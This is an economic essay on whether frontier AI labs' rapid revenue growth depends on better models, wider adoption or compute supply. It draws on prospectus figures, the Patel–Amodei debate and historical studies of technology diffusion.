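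The comparison with a new employee shows that today's models can't replace one, but customers may not have finished adopting what the models can already do. A firm can fit an employee into an existing job, but a tool that does a fifth of the job forces the firm to reorganize the rest. So AI may be spreading slowly because it can do only part of a job. If so, better models would increase revenue both by enlarging the market and by speeding up adoption.

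Patel also comes close to arguing in a circle. He writes that the labs' failure to earn trillions shows that his earlier definition of general intelligence was too narrow. If revenue is the measure of ability, a lack of ability can't also explain low revenue. His argument needs evidence about the models' abilities that doesn't depend on sales, and his video-editing and laboratory examples provide some.

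He overestimated the gap between lab revenue and what models as able as knowledge workers would earn, putting it at 10,000 times. At the end of 2025 the labs' combined run rate was $30 billion, and knowledge workers earned roughly 1,000 times as much. By the autumn of 2026 the ratio was about 300. He expected models to begin earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning from experience. But an estimate from the research newsletter Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, had the whole generative AI market already approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Either the models learned to do valuable work sooner than he expected, or adoption accounts for more of the revenue than he thought.

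### Amodei's reply

When Patel put the argument to him in February, Amodei described two fast exponential processes. Models become more capable, and "downstream of that" they spread through the economy, quickly but "not infinitely fast". Besides getting the approvals that large companies require, he said, someone has to change security permissions and ask the model to rewrite old software before an agent can work with it.

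Amodei and Patel disagree less than this suggests. Amodei said that today's models are not at the level of general intelligence Patel had in mind. He said everyone in Washington would know if anyone had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel was willing to accept that diffusion would slightly slow the use of such a system.

Amodei also linked rapid growth to better models. He said that powerful AI might be compelling enough for a company already earning hundreds of billions of dollars to grow 3x to 5x, or even 10x, a year. Nobody has built such systems yet, and he made no similar claim for existing models. He guessed that Anthropic's growth of 10x a year would slow somewhat during 2026.

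Amodei's account therefore gives adoption a large role but doesn't suggest that adoption alone could sustain growth. If capability stopped improving, adoption would continue only until customers had absorbed what the models could already do. Amodei sells models and has an interest in persuading investors that the next ones will be worth much more, but his claim that customers adopt slowly is less convenient for him, since it gives investors a reason to expect revenue to arrive later.

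### Breakthroughs and steady improvement

The new capabilities that growth may need could come from a breakthrough or from steady improvement. A breakthrough is an advance that existing methods would not produce even with more computing power and data. A model that could learn a job over six months, as a person does, might be one. Steady improvement means gains from methods the labs already use, such as fewer errors, the ability to complete longer tasks and competence in more kinds of software.

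The argument from successive S-curves requires only steady improvement in models. If thousands of tasks each become worthwhile at a different error rate, a model that makes slightly fewer errors every few months will keep making more of them worthwhile. Revenue could then grow quickly without a breakthrough behind each rise.

Anthropic's staff have gone through something like this, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Between 2023 and 2025, they used early chatbots to produce short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Agents then began to write and edit whole files. Now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. At each stage staff could delegate longer tasks, although the software around the models improved too.

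Steady improvement in models doesn't guarantee steady revenue growth, because the large markets may require very different levels of capability. If office work needs 99.9% reliability and models are at 99%, the labs could improve their models for a long time before that market opened, and the coding market could fill up in the meantime.

Patel thinks the existing methods will run into a limit of this kind. Companies already build practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need special training for every program they use. He takes the effort as a sign that the labs expect their models to keep generalising poorly, and he writes that nobody can automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills. He calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". In his view, steady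 improvement might bring in hundreds of billions of dollars, but trillions would need models that learn on the job. He expects that ability to arrive gradually, with early versions soon and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years after them.

Amodei told Patel that practice environments aren't meant to teach models every skill. He compared them with the text used to train OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection and did poorly on other kinds of writing, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to handle tasks nobody had trained it for. He expects broad practice to have the same effect, and he said that scaling up the present approach would be enough to produce trillions of dollars of revenue. His claim is about future models built with existing methods, so it doesn't imply that labs could earn trillions if capabilities stopped improving.

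Coding is the best evidence for his view. He said users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the existing code and learn what it needs. Patel replied that code is unusual because a codebase records much of what a new programmer would have to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. If Patel is right, the steady improvement that made coding agents sell will take longer to do the same for other office work. Spending on Cowork should eventually show which of them is right.

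### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's own plans depend on better models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined Anthropic's prospectus on his blog thezvi, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means AI agents become able to build and train their successors. He also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But writing code is only part of designing a model. Anthropic said in the amended filing that it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch article. It also said that it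 might soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though it had not found that any current model had done so. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its safety measures could make its capabilities improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors.

These statements show what Anthropic thinks it needs to compete, but they are weaker evidence about the whole market. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to mention anything that might go wrong. In the capability freeze, when every developer stops improving at once, Anthropic would not fall behind by failing to close the loop.

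Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests how much relative model quality can matter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a difficult period for the company's models. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Another Anthropic model, Fable, had problems over data retention. He expected growth to recover with Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, soon after that model's release. Opus 5.5 also cut the cost of each task, so its quality may not explain the whole rise.

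Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Saturation would support the case for new capabilities better than competition from a strong rival would, because a saturated market needs new uses to grow again, while a rival only moves sales from one lab to another. October's increase is some evidence against saturation, though one month can't rule it out.

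A lab also needs better models to protect its prices. Open models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well as closed models did four months earlier, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If Anthropic stopped improving its models and its competitors didn't, customers could soon buy something similar for much less. If every lab stopped, the four-month gap would remain, and Anthropic would keep some of its advantage.

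### Growth between releases

Revenue often grows without a recent major model release. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic added "another few billion" to its revenue in January 2026, between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Releases also don't guarantee faster growth. Anthropic released several models in 2026, but its growth still slowed in the third quarter.

This undermines the simple claim that growth surges with each new model and then stops. But under the S-curve argument, growth continues between releases because customers take months or years to adopt what a new model makes possible. January's growth could be the early part of the curve that began with Opus 4.5.

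A counterexample would be a lab whose revenue kept growing by several hundred percent a year without better models for longer than the adoption lag, perhaps three years. Labs release new models so often that nobody has been able to observe this. The closest case is OpenAI, whose revenue tripled in 2024 while it relied mainly on versions of GPT-4, but that was only one year, and OpenAI was improving those versions.

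### Crossing a threshold with better tools

Better tools offer a stronger reply, since they can make an existing model more reliable. Take the model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. Suppose engineers add software that catches nine out of ten mistakes and lets the model try the step once more, again with a 90% chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981

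With the same underlying model, the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to 83%, well above the 42% threshold. An improvement like this could open a new market even if models stopped getting more capable. Part of Claude Code's success may have come from running a program's tests and returning the errors to the model.

The gain depends on how many mistakes software can catch. If it catches only one in ten, each step succeeds 90.9% of the time and the whole task only 39% of the time, still below the threshold. Programmers can often test code automatically, but no program can reliably check whether a legal memo has the right emphasis or an editor has picked the best clip from an interview. Retrying also helps only if the model can sometimes do the step correctly, which it can't if it never understood the instructions.

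Tools can help with office work in other ways, such as by giving a model the right documents before it starts, which makes mistakes less likely. But where software can't detect the remaining errors, a person has to check for them, which uses up the time the customer was paying to save.

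## The case that growth will slow whatever drives it

Adoption and better models both raise demand for AI, but some limits on growth would apply however strong that demand became. Almost no large company has ever grown as fast as the labs, the world economy is finite, and a lab can't sell more work than its computers can do.

### What other companies have managed

In autumn 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for the year and projected about $100 billion for 2028. For Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, published that October, Greg Burnham looked for precedents. He had no complete database of company accounts, so he asked three AI models and spot-checked their answers by hand. He focused on American companies over the past fifty years and left out growth that came mainly from mergers and acquisitions.

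Burnham found seven American companies that went from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within ten years. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth during those years was 30% a year. Even that figure overstates how fast large companies generally grow, because he selected companies that reached $100 billion. He found one faster company abroad, TikTok's owner ByteDance, which took five years.

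He also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Nvidia had done it twice. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy did it in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and fell over the following two years.

Smaller companies have grown faster. Axios compared Anthropic with Google in its early years of search advertising, Zoom during the pandemic, and Snowflake, a data-storage company that set the standard for growth in business software. The table also includes the two labs' third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four to give a yearly figure.

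| Company | Size at the start, per year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, at its stock-market listing | over $400M | over 2x a year |
| Google, 2002 to 2005 | about $400M | about 2.5x a year |
| Zoom, during the pandemic | – | about 4x |
| Google, on reaching $10B | about $10B | 2x a year |
| Nvidia, its two best years before 2025 | about $28B | just over 2x in each |
| OpenAI, year to the third quarter of 2026 | a little over $13B | nearly 3x |
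| Anthropic, year to the third quarter of 2026 | $5.5B | 12.3x |

Judging by historical precedent, Burnham thought OpenAI would "probably not" meet its projection. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic grew at rates that would have looked implausible given the precedents he found. OpenAI nearly tripled from a base at which only three companies had even doubled. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, whereas Tesla and Meta took seven years to grow by a similar multiple. Run rates exaggerate the contrast, because Burnham used annual revenue. But Anthropic's recognised revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, seven times its total for all of 2025.

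Company history therefore can't set an upper limit on the labs' growth, but it is better evidence about how long such growth lasts. Gilead and Cheniere show that one extraordinary year is weak evidence about the next, and no company on Burnham's list kept growing at several hundred percent a year once its revenue had passed $10 billion. One trend favours the labs, since six of the seven American companies reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years.

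Anthropic also expects its growth to slow, warning in its prospectus that "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of a slowdown, because almost any company that had just grown 13-fold would have to tell investors the same thing.

### The size of the world economy

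You and Bye's calculation that AI growing at 3x a year would match the world economy in about six years needs only two numbers. The labs' combined run rate was about $131 billion in October 2026. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is about 900 times as much, and the number of years needed to grow 900-fold is

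log(900) / log(yearly growth multiple)

| Growth a year | Years until revenue equals 2025 world output | Share of 2025 world output after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9.8 | 0.4% |
| 3x | 6.2 | 1.0% |
| 4x | 4.9 | 1.8% |
| 10x | 3.0 | 11% |

Growth of 10x a year would therefore have to end very soon, and growth of 3x or 4x would have to end within a few years. Faster economic growth would barely delay this. If AI doubled the world economy, revenue growing at 3x a year would take only about eight months longer to catch up. The comparison is also loose, because world output excludes the goods and services that businesses buy from one another, while a lab's revenue includes money it passes on to chip and cloud companies.

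The calculation can't show that growth will slow next year. Two more years at 4x would take the labs to less than 2% of world output. A tighter limit comes from asking how much of the economy would pay for AI, and Burnham made a rough estimate for the products OpenAI had or would soon have in late 2025. He assumed that work people can do remotely accounts for about 20% of world output, that AI would make it 10% more productive and that OpenAI could collect 10% of the gain:

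$110 trillion × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = $220 billion

By October 2026 the two labs were already at 60% of that figure, and at 4x annual growth they would pass it in less than five months. But Burnham calls his numbers speculative, and small changes to them greatly change the total. If AI made the same work 30% more productive and the labs collected a fifth of the gain, the total would be $1.3 trillion, and 4x growth could last another 20 months.

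Both other camps could defend the larger figure, one because it expects better models and the other because it expects firms to make better use of current ones.

### Computing supply

Every answer a model gives uses computing capacity, or compute, so a lab's revenue also breaks down as

revenue = compute × revenue per unit of compute

If a lab's compute triples in a year, its revenue can triple without any increase in revenue per unit of compute. For revenue to grow 4x, each unit of compute has to bring in a third more, and for revenue to grow 10x, each unit has to bring in 3.3 times as much.

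OpenAI's revenue has closely followed its compute. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its annualised revenue at those dates was $2 billion, $6 billion and $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt each time. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, pointed out the pattern in January 2026 and argued that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

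The pattern held up reasonably well in 2026. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which at $10 billion per gigawatt would mean a run rate of $50 billion to $60 billion. In November the run rate was about $50 billion.

Causation could also run the other way, because a lab with more revenue can buy more compute and raise more money to pay for it. A gigawatt also supplies more computing power each year as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year while its electrical capacity grew 3x. OpenAI's run rate per unit of computing power fell from about $20,000 for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip at the end of 2023 to about $12,000 two years later. If that continued, a lab would need to grow its compute 4x a year to triple its revenue each year.

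Anthropic has followed a different path. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) gives the figures from the prospectus.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16B | $16.29B | 14.0x |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33B | $8.95B | 3.8x |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $0.50 | $1.82 | 3.7x |
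| Cost of serving customers | $1.02B | $2.38B | 2.3x |
| Serving customers as a share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | – |

In multiplicative terms, roughly half of the 14-fold growth came from buying more compute and the rest from earning more revenue per dollar of compute. Revenue per dollar started very low, with Anthropic spending $2.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents.

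Anthropic achieved this by earning six times as much revenue per dollar of serving cost, even as customers' share of its compute fell. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so when demand surged in early 2026, its compute bill didn't rise in proportion. Filling machines that are already paid for can raise revenue only until the machines are full, but gains from more efficient models can continue for longer. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of a lower price and greater efficiency combined.

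The long lead time also explains how a lab can run short of capacity. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its capacity for growth of 10x a year but had instead grown at an annualised rate of about 80x in the first quarter, when its run rate roughly tripled. Capacity planned for 10x a year grows about 1.8x a quarter. If Anthropic had just enough machines in January, by April customers would have wanted about 1.7 times as much as the machines could supply at January's efficiency.

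#### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic made up the difference with short-term compute deals, which cost much more than long-term ones. It had about $5 billion of these deals in the third quarter, according to MarketWatch. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

The loss overstates the reversal because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan reports that on the company's own adjusted measure, which excludes such charges and stock-based pay, profit rose slightly but the margin fell from 19% to 15%.

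Revenue per dollar of compute also stopped improving. Anthropic brought in $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion for that quarter and leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. MarketWatch reports that compute and infrastructure made up more than half of the company's $34.5 billion of expenses over nine months, so the third-quarter bill was at least $8.3 billion.

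| 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73B | $3.4B | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.56B | $5.6B | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $16.96B | at least $8.3B | at most $2.04 |

In the second quarter, compute spending rose 64% and revenue per dollar of compute rose by about half. In the third, spending rose by at least 49%, but revenue per dollar did not rise. Most of the slowdown therefore happened because revenue per dollar stopped rising. Part of the reason is that short-term compute became more expensive, so the same money bought fewer machines. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that the end of temporary discounts on compute rented from SpaceX also contributed.

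#### Commitments

Anthropic has responded by ordering far more capacity. By 30 September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and the November amendment to its prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, about $452 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026.

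That last figure roughly indicates how much growth Anthropic has already bought capacity for. The next table shows what its revenue would total over those twelve months at different growth rates, and how much revenue each committed dollar would have to support. In the third quarter, each committed dollar supported at most $2.04 of revenue.

| Growth in quarterly revenue over the year | Revenue in the twelve months | Revenue per committed dollar |
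|---|---|---|
| None | $68B | $0.96 |
| 2x | $107B | $1.51 |
| 3x | $141B | $2.00 |
| 4x | $174B | $2.46 |
| 10x | $349B | $4.93 |

The committed spending would support growth of about 3x at the third quarter's efficiency. Anthropic could reach 4x by raising revenue per dollar by about a fifth, or by buying extra compute at short notice. Growth of 10x would require more than twice the third quarter's efficiency. These figures are approximate because some of the commitments are for things other than compute, and Anthropic may pay for some capacity before or after using it.

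The first row shows the opposite danger. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it wouldn't cover the year's commitments, let alone salaries and fees to cloud partners. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal, however, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

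Anthropic has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so one bad year wouldn't ruin it. But a lab that orders too much compute may have to cut back if revenue falls short, so a cautious lab will order less than its most optimistic forecast requires. It will then often have too little compute when demand surges, which limits its growth.

#### The world's supply of chips

Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4x a year and the world's grew 3x, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, the labs' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

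The world's supply of AI compute grew about 3x in 2025, while the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70%. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that once the labs can no longer gain a larger share of the world's compute, sustaining 4x annual growth in their compute would require that spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion by 2030, about 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

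This limit is some way off, and it wouldn't stop growth altogether. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years. But it does mean that labs hoping to grow several hundred percent a year near the end of the decade would have to earn much more from each chip.

### How a shortage hides demand

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If that is true, its revenue figures are poor evidence either that growth needs new capabilities or that adoption and better products can sustain it.

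Suppose customers want 100 units of work a month but a lab can supply only 60. If a new model raises demand to 150 units, revenue doesn't change, and an observer might conclude that the model made no difference. Revenue also wouldn't change if wider adoption raised demand to 130 instead. When a new data centre later doubles supply to 120 units, revenue doubles in both cases, and observers credit any model or product released that month.

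A shortage could also make adoption look slower than it is, because a lab that can't serve its existing customers has little reason to sign up more. It could instead hide saturation, because revenue would keep rising until supply caught up, even if demand had stopped growing.

Prices are one clue to whether AI labs have more demand than they can meet, since a seller in that position would normally keep prices up. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that compute was scarce across the industry. Yet Anthropic lowered prices on new models and gave discounts in the third quarter, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI cut prices aggressively. Discounts suggest that at least some customers had good alternatives. The price cuts on new models are harder to interpret, because a more efficient model does more work on the same chips, so a lab can charge less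 for it without losing money.

Factors other than supply could also explain the third quarter. Mowshowitz mainly blames weaker models but also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can distort its run rate. The $10 billion jump in October fits a seasonal recovery, a better model or new capacity.

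The shortage is also partly a choice. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic could have served more customers by doing less research, but it would have risked falling behind its rivals.

If capabilities froze, labs would no longer have to divide their compute between training better models and serving customers. Anthropic could in principle switch most of its research compute to customers and serve nearly four times as much demand without buying more chips. Compute would therefore hold back growth less than it does now, at least at first. If demand grew 4x a year, the labs would use up the extra capacity in about twelve months.

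### How fast organisations change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications. They expect AI to spread slowly because they argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change, which takes decades for a general-purpose technology. More chips wouldn't remove that limit. They use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

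Safety is one reason for the delay. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, had performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals, banks and courts learn from such failures to test a system on their own cases before relying on it, and a higher benchmark score doesn't replace that testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish whether people use AI from how much they use it. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

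The labs' revenue has since grown far faster than this argument might suggest. If the whole economy took decades to adopt what existing models could do, adoption alone would produce growth well under 2x a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor weren't forecasting lab revenue, and slow change in the economy doesn't rule out fast growth from a tiny base. The two labs' sales equal about 0.1% of world output, so a few thousand companies with large software teams could multiply those sales several times over while most workplaces hardly changed.

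Amodei, by contrast, expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. Large companies' quick adoption of Claude Code supports his view, but programmers can test the model's output and undo its mistakes, while a hospital can't undo a missed case of sepsis. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, revenue growth will slow as sales shift from software teams to organisations like hospitals, even if the models keep improving and the labs have all the chips they want.

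## What past technologies show about the speed of adoption

Economists and marketing researchers have measured how quickly many earlier technologies spread, from hybrid corn to mobile phones. Their results bear on this disagreement about how quickly AI will spread, because they give a rough idea of how fast adoption alone can multiply a technology's users.

### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published what became the standard model of how a new product finds its buyers. He designed it for durable goods such as televisions, which a household buys once and keeps for years. In his model some people buy on their own initiative, and others buy because people around them already have. The yearly rate at which the remaining non-buyers buy is

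p + q × F

where F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate when nobody else owns the product. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the rate rises as more people own it. A third number, m, is how many people will ever buy, so the number of buyers so far is m × F. Only people who haven't bought yet can become new buyers, so F rises at a speed of

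dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

If p is zero, this is the logistic curve, with q as its starting growth rate. For a product launched at time zero, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Marketing researchers have fitted the model to many products and found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. The table shows how a product with those values spreads.

| End of year | Share of eventual buyers reached | Growth in buyers over the year |
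|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | – |
| 2 | 8.5% | 2.4x |
| 3 | 15% | 1.8x |
| 4 | 23% | 1.5x |
| 5 | 33% | 1.4x |
| 6 | 44% | 1.3x |

After the first year, an average product's number of buyers never grows by anything close to several hundred percent a year. In the fourth year it grows by only about half, even though more than three-quarters of the market has yet to buy. For revenue to quadruple that year, the average customer would have to spend about 2.6 times as much as the year before.

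Once a product is established, nearly all its growth comes from imitation, which can multiply the number of buyers by at most e^q in a year, where q is the imitation rate. At the average q of 0.38, that is about 1.5x. Some products spread much faster than average, but growth of 4x would need a q of about 1.4, nearly four times the average. More adopters alone would therefore not sustain growth of several hundred percent a year unless AI spread far faster than past products typically have.

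### What makes a technology spread quickly

The economist Zvi Griliches published a classic study of differences in speed in 1957. He followed the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed, which gave bigger harvests than older varieties. Farmers had to buy it again every spring, so hybrid seed resembles a lab's usage-based sales more closely than a television does. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each area:

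share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) explain what the three constants mean. K is the ceiling, the share that the technology eventually reaches. b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the curve's position in time, so that the technology reaches half its ceiling when t equals −a/b.

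Farmers in Iowa went from planting 10% of their corn land with hybrids to planting 90% in about four years. The ratio of hybrid to other corn land therefore grew 81-fold, or about 3x a year. On a logistic adoption curve, the share of land planted with hybrids can't grow faster than that ratio, so even adoption this fast limits growth to about 3x a year, well short of the labs' combined revenue growth of 4.7x in 2025.

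Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference between areas. Farmers switched sooner, and eventually more completely, where hybrids added more to their income. The starting dates depended on the seed companies, which had to develop hybrids for each region's soil and climate and began with the areas where they could sell the most. Farmers in parts of the South adopted hybrids years after farmers in Iowa, largely because nobody had yet bred one that suited their region.

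A firm that can't yet use an AI model may, like those southern farmers, look like a slow adopter when it is waiting for a product that works under its conditions. Whether that takes a better model or better software around an existing one would vary by case, as it does with coding agents.

Edwin Mansfield, another economist, applied similar curves in 1961 to twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. He also found that a technology spread faster when it was more profitable to adopt, and more slowly when it required a larger investment. If capabilities froze, labs would lose the faster adoption that comes from models becoming more profitable to use, though price cuts could replace some of it.

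#### Electric motors in factories

Factories took much longer to adopt electric power. The economic historian Paul David described the process in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies opened the first central generating stations in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until the early 1920s.

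A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. But few owners would scrap a sound building, so the change came only as owners built new factories and engineers learned to design them.

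The electric share rose from 5% to 50% in about twenty years, growing by roughly 12% a year. A logistic curve with that pace and a ceiling of 100% would take about thirty years to rise from 10% to 90%.

David was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. His comparison fits AI only in part, because a company can rent a language model over the internet and use it on computers it already owns. The company still has to reorganise its work, though, and the factories David studied show that this can take longer than installing the technology. The cost of power also fell during those decades, so slow reorganisation did not cause all of the delay.

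### Whether technologies spread faster than they used to

Hybrid corn and electric motors spread at very different speeds. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers more cases, and estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. This lag leaves out the years that people and firms in a country then take to use the technology fully, which matter more for the labs' revenue.

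Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
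| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the countries, the adoption lag falls by about two-thirds for each century later a technology was invented. In rich countries, where lags were shorter to begin with, it falls by about half.

The recent figures probably exaggerate how much adoption has sped up. The data for 4G end in 2023, fourteen years after its launch, so the average wait leaves out countries that 4G hadn't reached by then. Also, all the technologies that Fink and colleagues date to after 1990 are mobile networks, and a telephone company building a 4G network can use many of its 3G masts and sell to many of its 3G customers. A new AI model has a similar advantage when a lab sells it through an existing app, but Claude Code and Cowork needed each firm's approval.

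#### Depth of use

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it, so economists also measure how heavily each country uses a technology. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Mestieri separated arrival time from intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Late arrival shifts a country's adoption curve to the right, and light use shifts it down.

Heavy use of new technologies hasn't kept pace with their arrival in developing countries. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies about 53% as intensively as rich ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for the newer ones, even though those had arrived sooner after their invention. Mobile networks reversed the pattern, and developing countries appear to use them at least as much as rich countries do. But they measured mobile networks by how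 many people live within reach of a signal, so the reversal may show only that telephone companies built the networks, not that people use them.

For a lab that earns most of its money in rich countries, the trend in those countries would be more useful. Fink and colleagues report no trend there and take this as a sign that rich countries use old and new technologies equally well. But they measured each country's use relative to the average for rich countries, which guarantees that the rich-country average never changes, so their figures can't show whether rich countries now take more or less time to start using a new technology heavily.

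Depth also changes the shape of the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow a logistic path once researchers count how much adopters use them. A household that has electricity can go on using more of it for decades. Fink and colleagues use a curve with no ceiling, which in simplified form is

log(use) = A + B × t + C × log(years since arrival)

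A sets how heavily the country uses the technology, B is a steady trend that depends on productivity growth, and C controls how fast use rises after the technology arrives. Without the steady trend, use in the second year is 2^C times use in the first. If C were 2, a value chosen for illustration, use would be 4 times the previous year's level in the second year, 2.3 times in the third, 1.8 times in the fourth and 1.2 times in the tenth.

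Even without a limit on use, growth of several hundred percent a year therefore doesn't last. Use keeps rising, but its percentage growth falls as the technology ages.

### Technologies that improved as they spread

Nearly every technology in these studies got better or cheaper while people were adopting it, so its adoption curve partly reflects those changes. The personal computers that Americans bought in 2003 could do far more than the IBM PC of 1981, and the internet went from dial-up to broadband. No historical curve shows how many people would have bought computers if they had stopped improving in 1981.

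A technology can spread slowly because it is still too expensive, rather than because customers are cautious. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Both then took decades to spread, largely because solar panels and car batteries cost too much.

Improvements in a technology usually speed up its adoption and enlarge its eventual market, so historical adoption curves probably overstate how fast AI would spread if capabilities froze. But improvement can also slow adoption, because some customers put off buying a product when they expect a better one next year. If models stopped improving, firms that had been waiting might buy sooner.

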